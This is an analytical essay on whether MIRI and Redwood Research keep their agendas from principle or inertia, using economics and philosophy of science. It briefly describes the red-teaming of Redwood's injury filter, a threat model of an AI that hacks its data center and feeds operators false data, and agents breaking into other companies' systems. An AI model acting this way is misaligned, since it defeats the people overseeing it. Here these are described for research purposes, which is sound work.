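Heckman's remedy was to follow individuals for long enough to see them move in and out of work, and to allow each person a separate baseline. Pooling everyone together exaggerates the effect of past employment, because people who are inclined to work tend to be employed in both earlier and later periods. In Heckman's data, past employment did affect the later employment of married women beyond their childbearing years, but methods that handled individual differences badly greatly exaggerated the effect. A study that pooled all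 AI safety organizations and found that last year's agenda predicts this year's would exaggerate the effect of past agendas in the same way.

However, Heckman's distinction does not match the one between principled specialization and inertia, so even a perfect version of his test would leave some of the dispute unsettled. Skill and habit both come from having done the work, so both are true dependence on the past. Heckman listed on-the-job training and changes in people's preferences as possible causes of it. Lasting differences are not always principled either, since one founder may be convinced by good arguments and another may never reconsider anything.

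An outside shock that interrupts the work for reasons unrelated to its merits would help distinguish the explanations. Suppose a funder collapses and a group has to spend two years on something else. If the group goes back to its old agenda when funding resumes, conviction or surviving skill could explain that, but routine is a weaker explanation because it had been broken. If the group never goes back, and the case for the agenda hasn't changed, the earlier persistence was probably due in large part to routine.

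The second case is a researcher changing employers. Researchers who move take their beliefs and skills with them and leave the old organization's routines behind. If they continue the same work elsewhere, the old organization was probably not what kept them at it. But researchers tend to join groups that already agree with them, so one who changes both employer and topic may have chosen the new topic before moving.

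In another version of the urn model, some balls are replaced at random after every draw, regardless of the color drawn, so old draws gradually lose their value as evidence. If new staff arrived at random in the same way, an organization's agenda would drift as people came and went. An agenda that outlasts most of the original staff must be kept in place by something else, such as recruitment of people who already share the founding view or good arguments that persuade each new group of staff.

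### Lakatos's test and Feyerabend's objection

We can also ask how well the threat model itself has done. The philosopher Imre Lakatos wanted a way to tell healthy scientific traditions from failing ones without requiring scientists to abandon a theory at its first wrong prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that he judged whole research programs, each with a *hard core* of central claims that its members protect and auxiliary assumptions that they may revise. For example, when a planet strayed from its predicted path, Newton's followers kept the law of gravity and looked for another body that might be pulling on the planet.

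Lakatos called a program *progressive* if its successive theories predict new facts and some of those predictions come true. Newton's theory, for example, predicted when and where Halley's comet would return. A *degenerating* program predicts nothing new, or its new predictions keep failing and its members explain each failure afterwards. Lakatos's example was Marxism, which predicted that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrially developed society. When it came in Russia instead, Marxists added assumptions to explain why.

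A fact also counts only if rival programs did not predict it. The Hugging Face break-in would therefore do little to distinguish MIRI from Redwood, since both groups' threat models allow for agents that break into another company's systems. Under a later amendment by Lakatos's co-author Elie Zahar, facts that people already knew can count if nobody designed the hard core to explain them. Einstein devised his theory for other problems, but it also explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. By the same rule, a threat model that predates language models gets credit for explaining their behavior if it does so without special adjustments.

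Threat models are harder to test than Newton's theory because their central prediction concerns systems that do not exist yet. The claim that a superintelligent system would probably have the wrong goals implies nothing about a present-day chatbot without further assumptions about how the two relate. If today's models behave well, a defender of the claim can reply that they are not yet capable enough to behave otherwise. This may be true, and Lakatos would allow the reply. It is progressive if the defender specifies how capable a model must be before the bad behavior appears, but degenerating if that threshold rises each time a new model passes it.

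Lakatos's test assesses whether a research program is progressing, not why people work on it. People can stay with a progressive program out of habit, and careful people can work on a degenerating one. A degenerating program can also recover. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working with Lakatos, judged that the program explaining group differences in IQ by environment was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. In 1987 James Flynn documented large differences in scores between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental program became the more progressive of the two.

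Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, thought that cases like this made the test useless as a guide to action. His *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970) argues that the test has practical force only with a time limit, since what looks like decline may be the start of a long advance. But whatever the limit, one can ask, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Lakatos replied that philosophers should appraise programs and leave it to scientists and funders to decide what to do. In his view, people may stay with a degenerating program if they admit its failures. Feyerabend found this hard to distinguish from having no rules at all, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still treats the problem as open.

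If Feyerabend is right that no general rule fixes when a group should give up, a critic cannot show that MIRI or ARC keeps its agenda out of inertia just by saying it has had long enough. But an organization can set its own limit, and even if that limit is somewhat arbitrary, whether the organization keeps to it is evidence about how it makes decisions.

### Observations that could tell them apart

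| Observation | Under principled specialization | Under institutional inertia |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction to adverse results | Estimates or plans change, and change more after stronger results | Plans stay the same however strong the result, and staff explain it away |
| Stopping conditions stated in advance | Staff name specific conditions and stop when events meet them | Staff name none, keep them vague, or rewrite them once events meet them |
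| Reasons of people who leave | Reasons vary, and those who disagreed report that colleagues answered their objections | Leavers describe doubts that many colleagues shared and that had no effect on the agenda |
| Private and public beliefs | The two match, including when confidence has fallen | Staff are less confident in private, or the two match because doubters have left |
| Topics of new hires | Recruits work on what now looks best, which may differ from what senior staff do | Recruits join existing projects by default |

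Some of these observations are much stronger evidence in one direction than in the other. If staff anonymously give their organization's threat model far less credence than its public statements do, that is strong evidence that the organization does not keep its agenda out of belief in that model. A match between private and public views is only weak evidence for belief, because the doubters may have left. An organization that hires for topics its senior staff do not work on is probably keeping those staff on their current topics because of their skills. Hiring for the old topics is consistent with both belief and habit.

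Adverse results help distinguish the two explanations only if they vary in strength. A specialist may be right to change nothing after a small failed experiment because, as shown earlier, modest evidence only slightly changes the best division of researchers. Responding to a decisive failure exactly as to a trivial one would suggest inertia. Departures need particular care as evidence, because people who leave unhappily are more likely to explain why in public, and they may mistake a considered rejection of their argument for a refusal to listen.

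### How much one observation is worth

The strength of an observation as evidence depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable it is under one explanation than under the other. Suppose an observer begins with even odds between principled specialization and inertia. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and the last two rows assume events met the condition.

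| Observation | Probability if principled | Probability if inert | Resulting probability of inertia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept going after a bad result | 0.75 | 0.95 | 56% |
| Stated no stopping condition | 0.60 | 0.80 | 57% |
| Stated a condition, then ignored it | 0.12 | 0.18 | 60% |
| Stated a condition, then stopped | 0.28 | 0.02 | 7% |

Principled groups usually keep going after one bad result, so the first observation has a likelihood ratio of only 1.27 (0.95 divided by 0.75) in favor of inertia. Five such results in a row would raise the probability of inertia to about 77 percent if the results were independent. They seldom are, because a group with a good reason to discount the first result often has the same reason to discount the others.

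Each figure in the last row is the product of two assumed rates. If 40 percent of principled groups state a checkable condition for stopping and 70 percent of those keep to it, the probability that a principled group stops at a stated condition is 0.28. If 20 percent of inert groups state one and 10 percent of those keep to it, the probability for an inert group is 0.02. Because inert groups so rarely stop at a stated condition, doing so is fourteen times as probable for a principled group and is strong evidence of principled specialization.

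Principled groups don't do it often either. In a field split evenly between the two kinds, at most 15 percent of organizations would supply this evidence by these numbers, and the share would be that high only if events met every group's condition. For most organizations, observers will have only the weak evidence in the first two rows.

The result also depends on why the group stopped. If a grant ran out at the same time, an inert group might have stopped anyway. If its chance of stopping rises from 10 to 40 percent, the likelihood ratio falls from 14 to 3.5 and the probability of inertia is 22 percent. The condition would also be weaker evidence against inertia if staff wrote it after the first disappointing results.

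An organization's decision to stop a line of work under a condition it set in advance is evidence only about the part of its position that the condition covered. If a group promises to drop a type of experiment if it fails, and then does so, it has shown that it wasn't using that method out of habit. But it may never have said what would lead it to abandon its threat model, so it could still be keeping that out of habit.

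## How scientists elsewhere change direction

Researchers' existing skills are a good reason to stay with a second-best agenda only if switching would set them back a lot. The earlier example assumed a setback of two unproductive years. Economists and sociologists have estimated the actual setback in much larger fields, mostly in biomedicine. They have also studied what happens to a field when the scientist who dominated it dies.

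### The pivot penalty

Hill, Yin, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, used millions of papers and patents to measure how far researchers move from their earlier work. For each paper, they compared the journals in its reference list with the journals the same author had cited before. A paper that cites the same journals in the same proportions scores 0, and one that cites none of them scores 1. A cancer biologist's paper that cited only economics journals would score 1 or close to it.

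They then counted how often papers became hits, defined as the most cited 5 percent for their field and year. Papers closest to their authors' earlier work became hits 7.4 percent of the time, compared with 2.2 percent for those furthest from it. The penalty appears in nearly every field of science and has grown over the past five decades.

Researchers who move a long way may differ from those who stay, for example because their old work was going badly. Hill and colleagues therefore also looked at events that forced or tempted people to move, including the Covid-19 pandemic, and still found substantial penalties. The pandemic is the closest case to AI safety, because many scientists had an excellent reason to change topic quickly and still faced a penalty.

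For a group told to change course, the gap between 7.4 and 2.2 percent is a rough guide to how much a distant move lowers the chance of a hit. If the move itself caused the whole gap, a distant topic would need to be more than three times as valuable to make up for it. A nearby topic would need a much smaller advantage. But the score compares each paper with its author's own past work, so researchers who stay in a new area soon stop counting as newcomers. The gap applies to the period just after a move and does not mean that they will be a third as productive for the rest of their careers.

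*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) is a referee's report on an earlier version of the study. The referee raised other possible explanations for the pivot penalty, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals want to publish, and also thought the study paid too little attention to the benefits of pivoting. For instance, if unfamiliar work takes longer to win recognition, citation counts will understate its value.

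Some of the penalty for changing fields also does not come from losing expertise. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found a penalty in PhD admissions, where applicants have not yet built much expertise or reputation to lose. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new field seemed to remove about three quarters of that penalty, which suggests that evaluators are wary of outsiders. They may have some reason to be, since applicants who changed fields and enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work.

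Staying on a topic can also cost scientists funding. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) studied American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China and then had trouble getting funding as relations between the two countries worsened. Many changed topics. Those who moved further from their old topics lost less funding but tended to have less impact. Citations alone would make moving look like a mistake because they leave out the difference in funding.

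### The price of moving a scientist

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, lets most applicants propose their own topics but also sets money aside for calls for proposals on topics it chooses. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to change what scientists work on.

Myers examined 20.2 million pairings of a scientist with a funding call. The scientist applied in about one pairing in 1,800. An algorithm scored how similar each call was to the scientist's earlier publications, giving more weight to rare topics that appeared in both. Scientists were more likely to apply when the budget was larger or the topic was closer to their earlier work, and comparing the two effects gives the extra money needed to offset a given difference in topic.

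A scientist would need about four times the funding to move one standard deviation further from earlier work. An earlier version of the study put the increase at $1 million a year and called the change of direction "a qualitatively small difference", according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). For example, a virologist who has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys might next test a dengue vaccine in monkeys. Getting the virologist to work instead on a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would take roughly four times the funding. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

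The estimate may be too high. NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted calls to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio, so the topics may be ones that scientists already found unattractive. Part of the money would then compensate scientists for working on a dull topic.

It also combines several obstacles to changing topics. A single piece of laboratory equipment can cost more than $100,000, learning a new field takes time, and scientists have preferences about their work. A virologist who refuses to switch because retraining would take years looks the same in these data as one who prefers the old topic. The test suggested earlier, an offer to pay for retraining, is therefore less informative. If even small moves are this expensive, refusing a modest grant is weak evidence of habit.

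Myers also estimated how productive the grants were, and concluded that the extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue it. A funder can therefore be right to pay a high price for a change of direction, even if the scientists would have been right to refuse it without the money.

### Finnish newspapers

Changing direction may also threaten an organization's survival, as Hannan and Freeman's theory predicts, though Kelly and Amburgey found no such effect among airlines. In a larger test, *Resetting the Clock* (Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett, 1993) studied 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years.

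This time the prediction held. A newspaper's risk of failure rose immediately after a change. The title refers to the idea that a major change puts an old organization back in the position of a new one, with untested routines and a higher chance of closing. The effect also depended on the type of change and how much time had passed. Amburgey and colleagues described change as both disruptive and adaptive, because a newspaper that survived the dangerous period could end up better suited to its surroundings.

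However, a newspaper that is losing readers has more reason to change and is also more likely to close. Statistical models can only partly separate the effect of changing from the effect of losing readers, so the study is weaker evidence of cause and effect than an experiment would be.

A director of an AI safety nonprofit could reasonably take the result as a reason for caution, since an organization that expects dangerous AI within a few years may not have time to recover from a major change. But survival is a better measure of success for a newspaper than for a group that exists to prevent a catastrophe. If the old agenda has become worthless, it is better to accept a considerable risk of closure and adopt a useful one, especially since the staff could work elsewhere if the organization closed.

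### When an eminent scientist dies

These obstacles explain why people already in a field might stay there, but not why others stay out. The physicist Max Planck thought that new truths win because their opponents eventually die, but researchers who tested whether older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary ideas have found little evidence that they are. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) instead asked whether an eminent scientist's presence affects what everyone else does.

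A leading scientist's death can help show how a dominant figure affects a field's direction, because its timing usually has nothing to do with the state of the research. Comparing fields that have a dominant figure with fields that don't would not show this, because promising fields attract eminent people. Azoulay and colleagues identified 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. Their median age was 61, and about two in five died suddenly.

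They defined a subfield as the set of articles that an algorithm judged similar in content to one of the scientist's late papers. They matched it with subfields built around comparable papers by eminent scientists who were still alive. For example, Ira Herskowitz, a yeast biologist who died of cancer in 2003, had published a paper in *Science* in 1998. One of the comparison subfields centered on a hepatitis C paper published in the same journal that year by a scientist of about the same seniority. They compared 3,076 subfields that lost a leading figure with 31,142 that did not. The two groups were on similar paths until the deaths.

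After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7 percent less in the subfield than expected from the comparison. Other scientists published 8.6 percent more, which offset the collaborators' decline within five years. The gains were largest in highly cited work. The number of articles by non-collaborators in the top 1 percent for citations rose by about 38 percent, with no clear change in the least cited quarter.

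Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before, rather than from the dead scientist's rivals. The newcomers worked on its central questions but drew on more recent ideas and mostly cited research from elsewhere.

Only three of the 452 eminent scientists had recently sat on the panels that review NIH grants, and only three others had edited journals, so few were in a position to block outsiders. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders did not want to challenge someone so prominent. Articles by non-collaborators rose by about 18 percent in subfields whose leading scientist had above-median funding, compared with 1 percent in the others.

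Surviving collaborators may have kept outsiders away too. Work by outsiders rose by about 14 percent in subfields where few of these collaborators sat on grant panels, but did not rise where more of them did. Close-knit subfields also seemed to attract fewer newcomers. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result because the deaths did not determine which subfields were close-knit or had well-placed collaborators, and several of the differences could be due to chance.

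The scientists who died may have had good reason to stay with their topics, given their decades of expertise. Their presence still discouraged people with different ideas, who had not put in the work of learning the old approach. The difficulty of switching can justify an organization's decision to keep its own agenda, but not the absence of competing agendas on the same problem.

The overall loss from keeping newcomers out is also uncertain. Newcomers did not publish more in total, so their new work replaced work they would have done in other subfields. Azoulay and colleagues concluded in an earlier version of their paper that star scientists hold on to their position "a bit too long", but in the published article they call the implications for welfare ambiguous.

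### Where AI safety differs

AI safety is a far smaller field. American medical schools alone had more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, which is why researchers could detect an 8.6 percent change across thousands of subfields. Among a handful of AI safety organizations, one large grant or one new team would hide an effect of that size. The findings suggest what to look for in these organizations' histories, but nobody could repeat the studies on so few organizations.

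AI safety is also a young field, and many of its researchers have short publication records and so less accumulated expertise to lose. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that gatekeeping may even help a field early on, when people need shared assumptions and methods to build on each other's work. That is a possible defense of a founder who dominated the early years of AI safety, but it becomes less persuasive as the field matures.

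AI changes so quickly that researchers' skills can lose value even if they stay on the same agenda. Suppose that in the earlier retraining example, work on the present agenda becomes 20 percent less valuable each year while work on the rival agenda keeps its value. A researcher who switches then makes up for the time spent retraining after four years instead of six, having done 3 units of good compared with 2.95 for one who stayed. Studies of slower fields may therefore make staying look more prudent than it is in AI safety.

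Access to AI systems also matters. Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to have the advantage in sciences that depend on expensive, specialized equipment, and they leave open whether their results apply to industrial research. Much AI safety research needs the most capable models, which a few companies own. An outsider with a better idea may be unable to test it on those models even after a leading researcher has gone.

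Finally, AI safety depends on few funders. The NIH also dominates its field, but the scientists Myers studied could ignore a targeted call and apply for its ordinary grants on a topic of their own. A nonprofit whose main donor loses interest in its agenda may have no such alternative, so the donor might redirect it with far less than a fourfold increase. The donor could just as easily keep it on an old agenda, even if the staff would rather change.

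## Organizations that changed their agendas: MIRI and Redwood Research

MIRI changed its main line of work five times between 2000 and 2023, and Redwood Research gave up two research programs within about two years of starting. Both groups explained these decisions in writing or in interviews, sometimes at the time and sometimes years later. Their accounts show which of its views each group abandoned, and on what evidence.

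### MIRI's first twenty years

MIRI's founders wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI because they assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, Yudkowsky looked into the question and decided that he had been "completely wrong", and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. This is the only time MIRI has reversed its view of the danger. No AI system of the time was capable enough to test the assumption, so Yudkowsky changed his mind because of an argument.

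From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mostly built communities of people interested in extinction risks and in reasoning well. In 2013 it took up Agent Foundations, mathematical research on idealized agents that includes questions such as how an agent should reason about a world it is part of. In 2017 it moved its main effort to a new set of alignment projects that needed much more engineering. That December, MIRI (2017) described its mission as ensuring that smarter-than-human AI "has a positive impact on the world", a goal broad enough to fit almost any agenda.

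The 2017 program lasted about three years. In December 2020, Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. They had nothing to replace it with, and Soares said they were still looking for a plan that might work.

Soares judged the program by its leaders' loss of hope rather than by a target they had set beforehand. MIRI had also kept most of the research private. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the results justified stopping or had already justified it a year earlier.

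MIRI could have afforded to continue its main program, however. It received so much money in 2020 and 2021 that it ran no fundraiser for six years, yet its annual spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022. It cut back the program before it had another one, which is hard to explain as inertia.

### The turn to policy

During 2021 and 2022, MIRI kept its Agent Foundations team at the same size, supported the 2017 projects on a smaller scale, and published long explanations of why it thought the situation was dire. In 2023 it made policy and communications its priority. Malo Bourgon, who became chief executive that year, gave the reasons in the 2024 update.

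MIRI changed its agenda partly because it had lost hope in technical research. Bourgon wrote that neither MIRI nor anyone else had made much progress compared with what the problem required. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some staff more than they expected, which suggested that dangerous AI might need few further advances. Most of the MIRI researchers who answered a poll that fall expected AGI within ten years.

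Government action had also begun to look possible. Yudkowsky's *TIME* article calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum Bourgon attended, the majority leader opened by asking participants how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. Bourgon wrote that MIRI would not have predicted this level of interest a year earlier.

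MIRI still considered such policy work "very unlikely to save us", but it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. A small group can have good reason to change its whole agenda over a difference like that. The eight researchers in the earlier example were too few to divide, so if a different option becomes the best one, it is the best place for all eight.

The update also printed an objection from a staff member identified only as Lisa. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) names Lisa Thiergart as the manager of its research program. Lisa accepted a short-term push on policy but thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run. She wanted more experimental work and arguments aimed at government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies instead of the general public. She expected more from influencing those companies over the next one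 to three years than from regulation.

This is the argument from skill, and Thiergart, who ran the research, had an obvious interest in it. MIRI's leaders overruled her. Her published objection shows that staff could disagree in public, but she disputed the agenda and the theory of change, not the threat model.

MIRI then shifted its money and staff toward outreach and governance. It spent about $7.1 million in 2025, when its book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list and its governance team drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. Its 2026 budget set aside $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, most of it on governance. In 2026 MIRI also started AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis, and published policy memos. One was about an internal OpenAI model that had disproved a central conjecture in geometry,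 and another collected Chinese statements in favor of cooperating on AI governance.

The change put MIRI's funding at risk. In late 2024 MIRI wrote that it did not know how many of the donors who had funded alignment research in 2019 would also fund communications and policy. If too few did, it would have to scale back drastically. Its fundraiser a year later raised $3.4 million of the $6 million it sought. Until two large gifts arrived, MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 raising money. By the time it received those gifts, it had been committed to the new strategy for more than two years.

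### Twenty years with one threat model

MIRI's central claim has stayed the same through these changes. Since about 2003, MIRI has argued that a smarter-than-human AI will not be good by default, and that building one before anyone knows how to align it would be a catastrophe.

Principled specialization explains this easily. The claim is about systems that nobody has built, while the evidence of the past twenty years has mostly been about methods and politics, and MIRI did change its mind about those. It also became more hopeful when the public responded better than it had expected, which shows that it responds to good news as well as bad.

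Bourgon wrote in the update that if a "stereotypical" MIRI belief or strategy turned out to be wrong, the organization should "just ditch" it. MIRI has dropped failed strategies several times, but the only clear case of it dropping a belief about the danger itself was in 2003, when the institute was three years old and had little to lose.

In the same passage, Bourgon described MIRI as a place for people who share "a loose set of intuitions" about the difficulty of the problem. Since MIRI attracts people who already have these intuitions, agreement among its staff is weak evidence that the threat model is right. A 2025 reply to readers, apparently from MIRI staff, called the organization "nearly a ship of Theseus", meaning that almost all of its original staff had been replaced. If so, something other than the original staff's habits has kept the threat model in place. Good arguments might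 have persuaded each new group, but MIRI also hires people who already find the arguments convincing, and Yudkowsky has been there since the beginning.

A reader who commented on MIRI's update objected more specifically that past failures to solve alignment were poor evidence that the problem was too hard. The reader estimated that only ten or twenty people had tried to find original approaches, and said that many of them thought about alignment in similar terms. Physicists had similarly spent decades looking for the ether because they all took the idea of absolute rest for granted. The reader thought MIRI might be relying too much on its own concepts and then deciding that further effort was hopeless.

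The strength of this objection depends on how independent the attempts were. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment has a 50 percent chance of being solvable in the time available, and that if it is solvable, one serious attempt has a 20 percent chance of success. After one failure, the chance that it is solvable falls to 44 percent. After ten independent failures, it falls to about 10 percent. But if the ten attempts have so much in common that they all succeed or fail together, ten failures are no more evidence than one, and the chance stays at 44 percent.

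MIRI can answer that it also looked at everyone else's work. It thought most of the field was either working on irrelevant problems or assuming away the hard part. But someone who doubts MIRI's concepts will doubt that judgment too, because MIRI used those concepts to decide which part was hard.

Other readers asked what would happen if alignment research began to go well. One argued that people should then trust MIRI less on other subjects, but worried that most people could not tell real progress from fake. A reply on MIRI's behalf called the difficulty of alignment "cruxy for us", meaning that MIRI would reconsider its plans if it came to think alignment was easier. This is a partial stopping condition, but it includes no measure of progress that an outsider could check, and it applies more clearly to MIRI's campaign for a halt than to its threat model.

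MIRI's history is therefore good evidence against inertia in its agenda and theory of change, but weak evidence about its threat model, which has never undergone a test that both MIRI and its critics accepted in advance.

### Redwood's first two programs

Buck Shlegeris, one of Redwood's founders, had worked on the MIRI program that Soares declared a failure. Redwood began in mid-2021 with about six people and a project on adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that make a model fail and then training the model on them.

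The project used a language model that continued pieces of fan fiction. Redwood wanted a filter that would never let through a continuation in which somebody got hurt, as a stand-in for an AI that must never cause a catastrophe. Contractors wrote passages meant to fool the filter, and Redwood trained it on those passages.

In a public question-and-answer session in October 2021, someone asked Redwood Research to imagine that it was 2027 and the organization had achieved nothing useful. Redwood answered that it might have run its projects badly, that well-run projects might have failed anyway, or that successful projects might have turned out not to matter. It said the last felt like "a big risk". Redwood thought that if it was going to fail, it would probably do so before using a hundred researcher-years. It had considered failure early on, but it did not say what result would make it stop.

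In late 2021 Redwood Research's leaders decided that the filter project was going well enough to expand, so they opened a second program on interpretability and planned to double the technical staff every six months. In May 2022 Redwood reported that adversarial training had made the filter more robust against three types of attack.

That September, Redwood Research published a much less favorable account and apologized for the tone of the first one. The filter still failed on ordinary passages picked at random, and adversarial training had not made those failures rarer. After about forty minutes of trying, a staff member wrote a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, which the filter rated as 0.1 percent likely to describe an injury.

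Redwood thought that poor choices in the training process could explain the results, so it saw them as weak evidence against adversarial training. It called the method one of the most promising approaches to the problem and went on to simpler tasks that a computer could check. Progress on those was also slow, and by early 2023 Redwood had largely given up the program. The effort lasted about a year and a half, including several months after Redwood had admitted that it had fallen well short of its goal.

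Redwood gave up interpretability faster. In their 2026 podcast, Shlegeris and Greenblatt recalled that Redwood had developed causal scrubbing, a method for scoring how well an explanation accounts for what a network does. When they applied it to explanations researchers had already published or proposed, the scores were unimpressive. Greenblatt had meanwhile studied how very small language models choose between the words "is" and "was", and had found many minor rules with no simple description.

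In December 2022, during a week's break in Redwood's interpretability training course, Shlegeris walked around the empty classroom wondering whether the work was worth the effort. He and Greenblatt listed problems that interpretability might solve and usually found an easier solution. Redwood turned against its interpretability program about a year after starting it, and more than two years before Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its interpretability work.

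This episode is the best evidence in either history that an organization responded to results. Redwood built a measure that could show its own program was doing badly, used it, and acted on what it found. But Redwood was only eighteen months old and had few settled routines, so the episode is weak evidence of how an organization of MIRI's age would behave.

Since late 2023, Redwood's main program has been AI control. By then only four full-time staff remained, and the leaders seriously considered closing the organization and taking jobs at AI companies, where they could put the new ideas into practice. Since they were willing to consider closing Redwood for the sake of its work, they are probably not keeping it going out of habit.

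Like MIRI, Redwood has changed its threat model far less than its programs, as both explanations predict. According to the 2022 account of the filter project, its researchers worried most about an AI that hacks the data center it runs in and feeds the operators false data so that everything seems fine. Redwood's present program is also about such systems.

### Whether Redwood changed too slowly or too fast

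In March 2023, anonymous critics published a long assessment of Redwood after showing it a draft. By their count, Redwood had received about $14 million for its own operations, and they thought it had produced too little research for the money. They blamed a shortage of experienced machine-learning researchers. Hundreds of people had spent almost a decade failing to make models robust in this way, and the critics thought Redwood would have realized it needed a new idea if it had studied that literature more thoroughly. They also objected that Redwood expanded its programs before finding out whether they worked.

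The critics praised Redwood's willingness to abandon work that was not succeeding, and said that many other organizations, especially academic labs, get stuck on one mediocre agenda. But they complained that Redwood would have changed agendas less often, and with less disruption, if it had received better advice at the start.

An academic who had advised the project replied that any ambitious project looks doomed once it has failed, and that people had warned him against many of his own most successful projects. He thought Redwood had chosen a good problem but handled it badly, and that it should have recognized within a month or two that the later, simpler experiments were not working. Redwood's chief executive at the time agreed that the organization was producing too little and attributed much of this to its structure and management.

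Shlegeris later accepted much of the criticism. He wished that Redwood had begun with a one-month project where doing badly would have mattered little. He also said that Redwood took up interpretability partly because he thought he was good at inventing mathematical concepts, which turned out to be "absolutely not the most relevant skill set". Skill is one of the two good reasons for keeping an agenda, but an organization can be wrong about what it is good at. A group that never checks its results could go on citing a strength it lacks for much longer than Redwood, which checked and found its mistake within about a year.

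There is also some evidence that Redwood left adversarial training too early. Anthropic later trained filters, which it called constitutional classifiers, to stop people from getting dangerous answers out of its chatbots. Greenblatt thinks Redwood might have been able to produce a version of that work in 2022 or 2023, and that it could have been "a huge win". Shlegeris said the main difference was that Redwood had used an artificial definition of failure, a violent story instead of a harmful answer.

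An Anthropic researcher told Shlegeris that Redwood's paper had not had much influence on Anthropic's classifiers. The portfolio argument depends on groups learning from each other's results, but these two groups seem to have developed similar methods separately despite being in close contact.

Greenblatt now wonders whether Redwood has overcorrected by choosing projects that seem achievable over ambitious ones. An organization that prides itself on changing course can also give up on an agenda too early, as Zollman's unlucky researchers did.

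### Who writes the histories

Nearly all the reasons given for these decisions come from the organizations themselves, and such statements can mislead. Readers who had only Redwood's first report on the filter would think that the first program had succeeded. Shlegeris said that Redwood was competing with Anthropic for recruits at the time and felt pressure to look strong and competent.

Later accounts have different faults. Shlegeris and Greenblatt were describing events from three or four years earlier, and Shlegeris said he wished he had better records of what they had been imagining at the time. MIRI's 2024 history gives detailed reasons for the change MIRI had just made but none for the moves of 2013 and 2017. An account is easier to trust when an older document supports it, as Soares's December 2020 statement does for MIRI and the September 2022 report does for Redwood.

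Both organizations also survived, and looking only at survivors can make changes of agenda seem rarer or more common than they were. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten organizations change their agendas and ten keep them, and that six of those that changed close but only two of those that didn't. Four that changed and eight that didn't would remain, so keeping an agenda would look twice as common as changing it. If changing agendas instead helps organizations survive, the survivors will make the field look more flexible than it was.

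MIRI and Redwood were also in a good position to survive admitting failure. MIRI had years of savings when it gave up on the 2017 program. Redwood got most of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose then co-head, Holden Karnofsky, sat on Redwood's board, so its main funder could learn directly why a program had ended. A group with no savings and a donor less involved in its work would have had a stronger reason to keep calling its first program a success.

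## The same results, different responses: interpretability and ARC

Redwood's history cannot show whether another careful group would have given up interpretability on the same evidence. Comparing several teams comes closer. If teams that know the same results respond differently, the difference must come from their earlier beliefs, their skills, the time they think they have, their employers or their habits.

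Two teams can take full account of the same results and still respond differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one team is 70 percent confident in an approach and another is 40 percent confident, and that each will continue while its confidence stays above 25 percent. Both then see results that are three times as likely if the approach is a dead end as if it works. The first team drops to 44 percent and continues, while the second drops to 18 percent and stops. A team acting out of inertia would also continue, so the comparison is most useful when teams explain which belief led to their decision.

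Teams working on mechanistic interpretability have done this unusually openly, and they know each other's results. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) surveyed what the field had failed to solve, and researchers from both Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among its co-authors.

### A dictionary for a network's activity

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its next word from them. These numbers are hard to interpret because a single neuron rarely stands for a single concept. *The Story So Far*, an explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with an example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Such combinations let a network with tens of thousands of neurons represent millions of concepts.

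A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a dictionary of such combinations. It rewrites each list of activations as a mixture of a few dictionary entries, then tries to rebuild the original list from the mixture. Researchers usually score it on how few entries it needs and how accurately it rebuilds the list. They don't specify which concepts it should find, and many hoped that its entries would be the concepts the model itself uses. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the field's larger goal as a highly accurate MRI that would fully reveal the inner workings of a model.

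### Google DeepMind's tests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It found designs that scored better but did not know what a better score meant. In its December 2025 account, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team said it had joined this research to find out whether autoencoders could make any activation readable, and that it did not feel it had learned much either way in the first six months.

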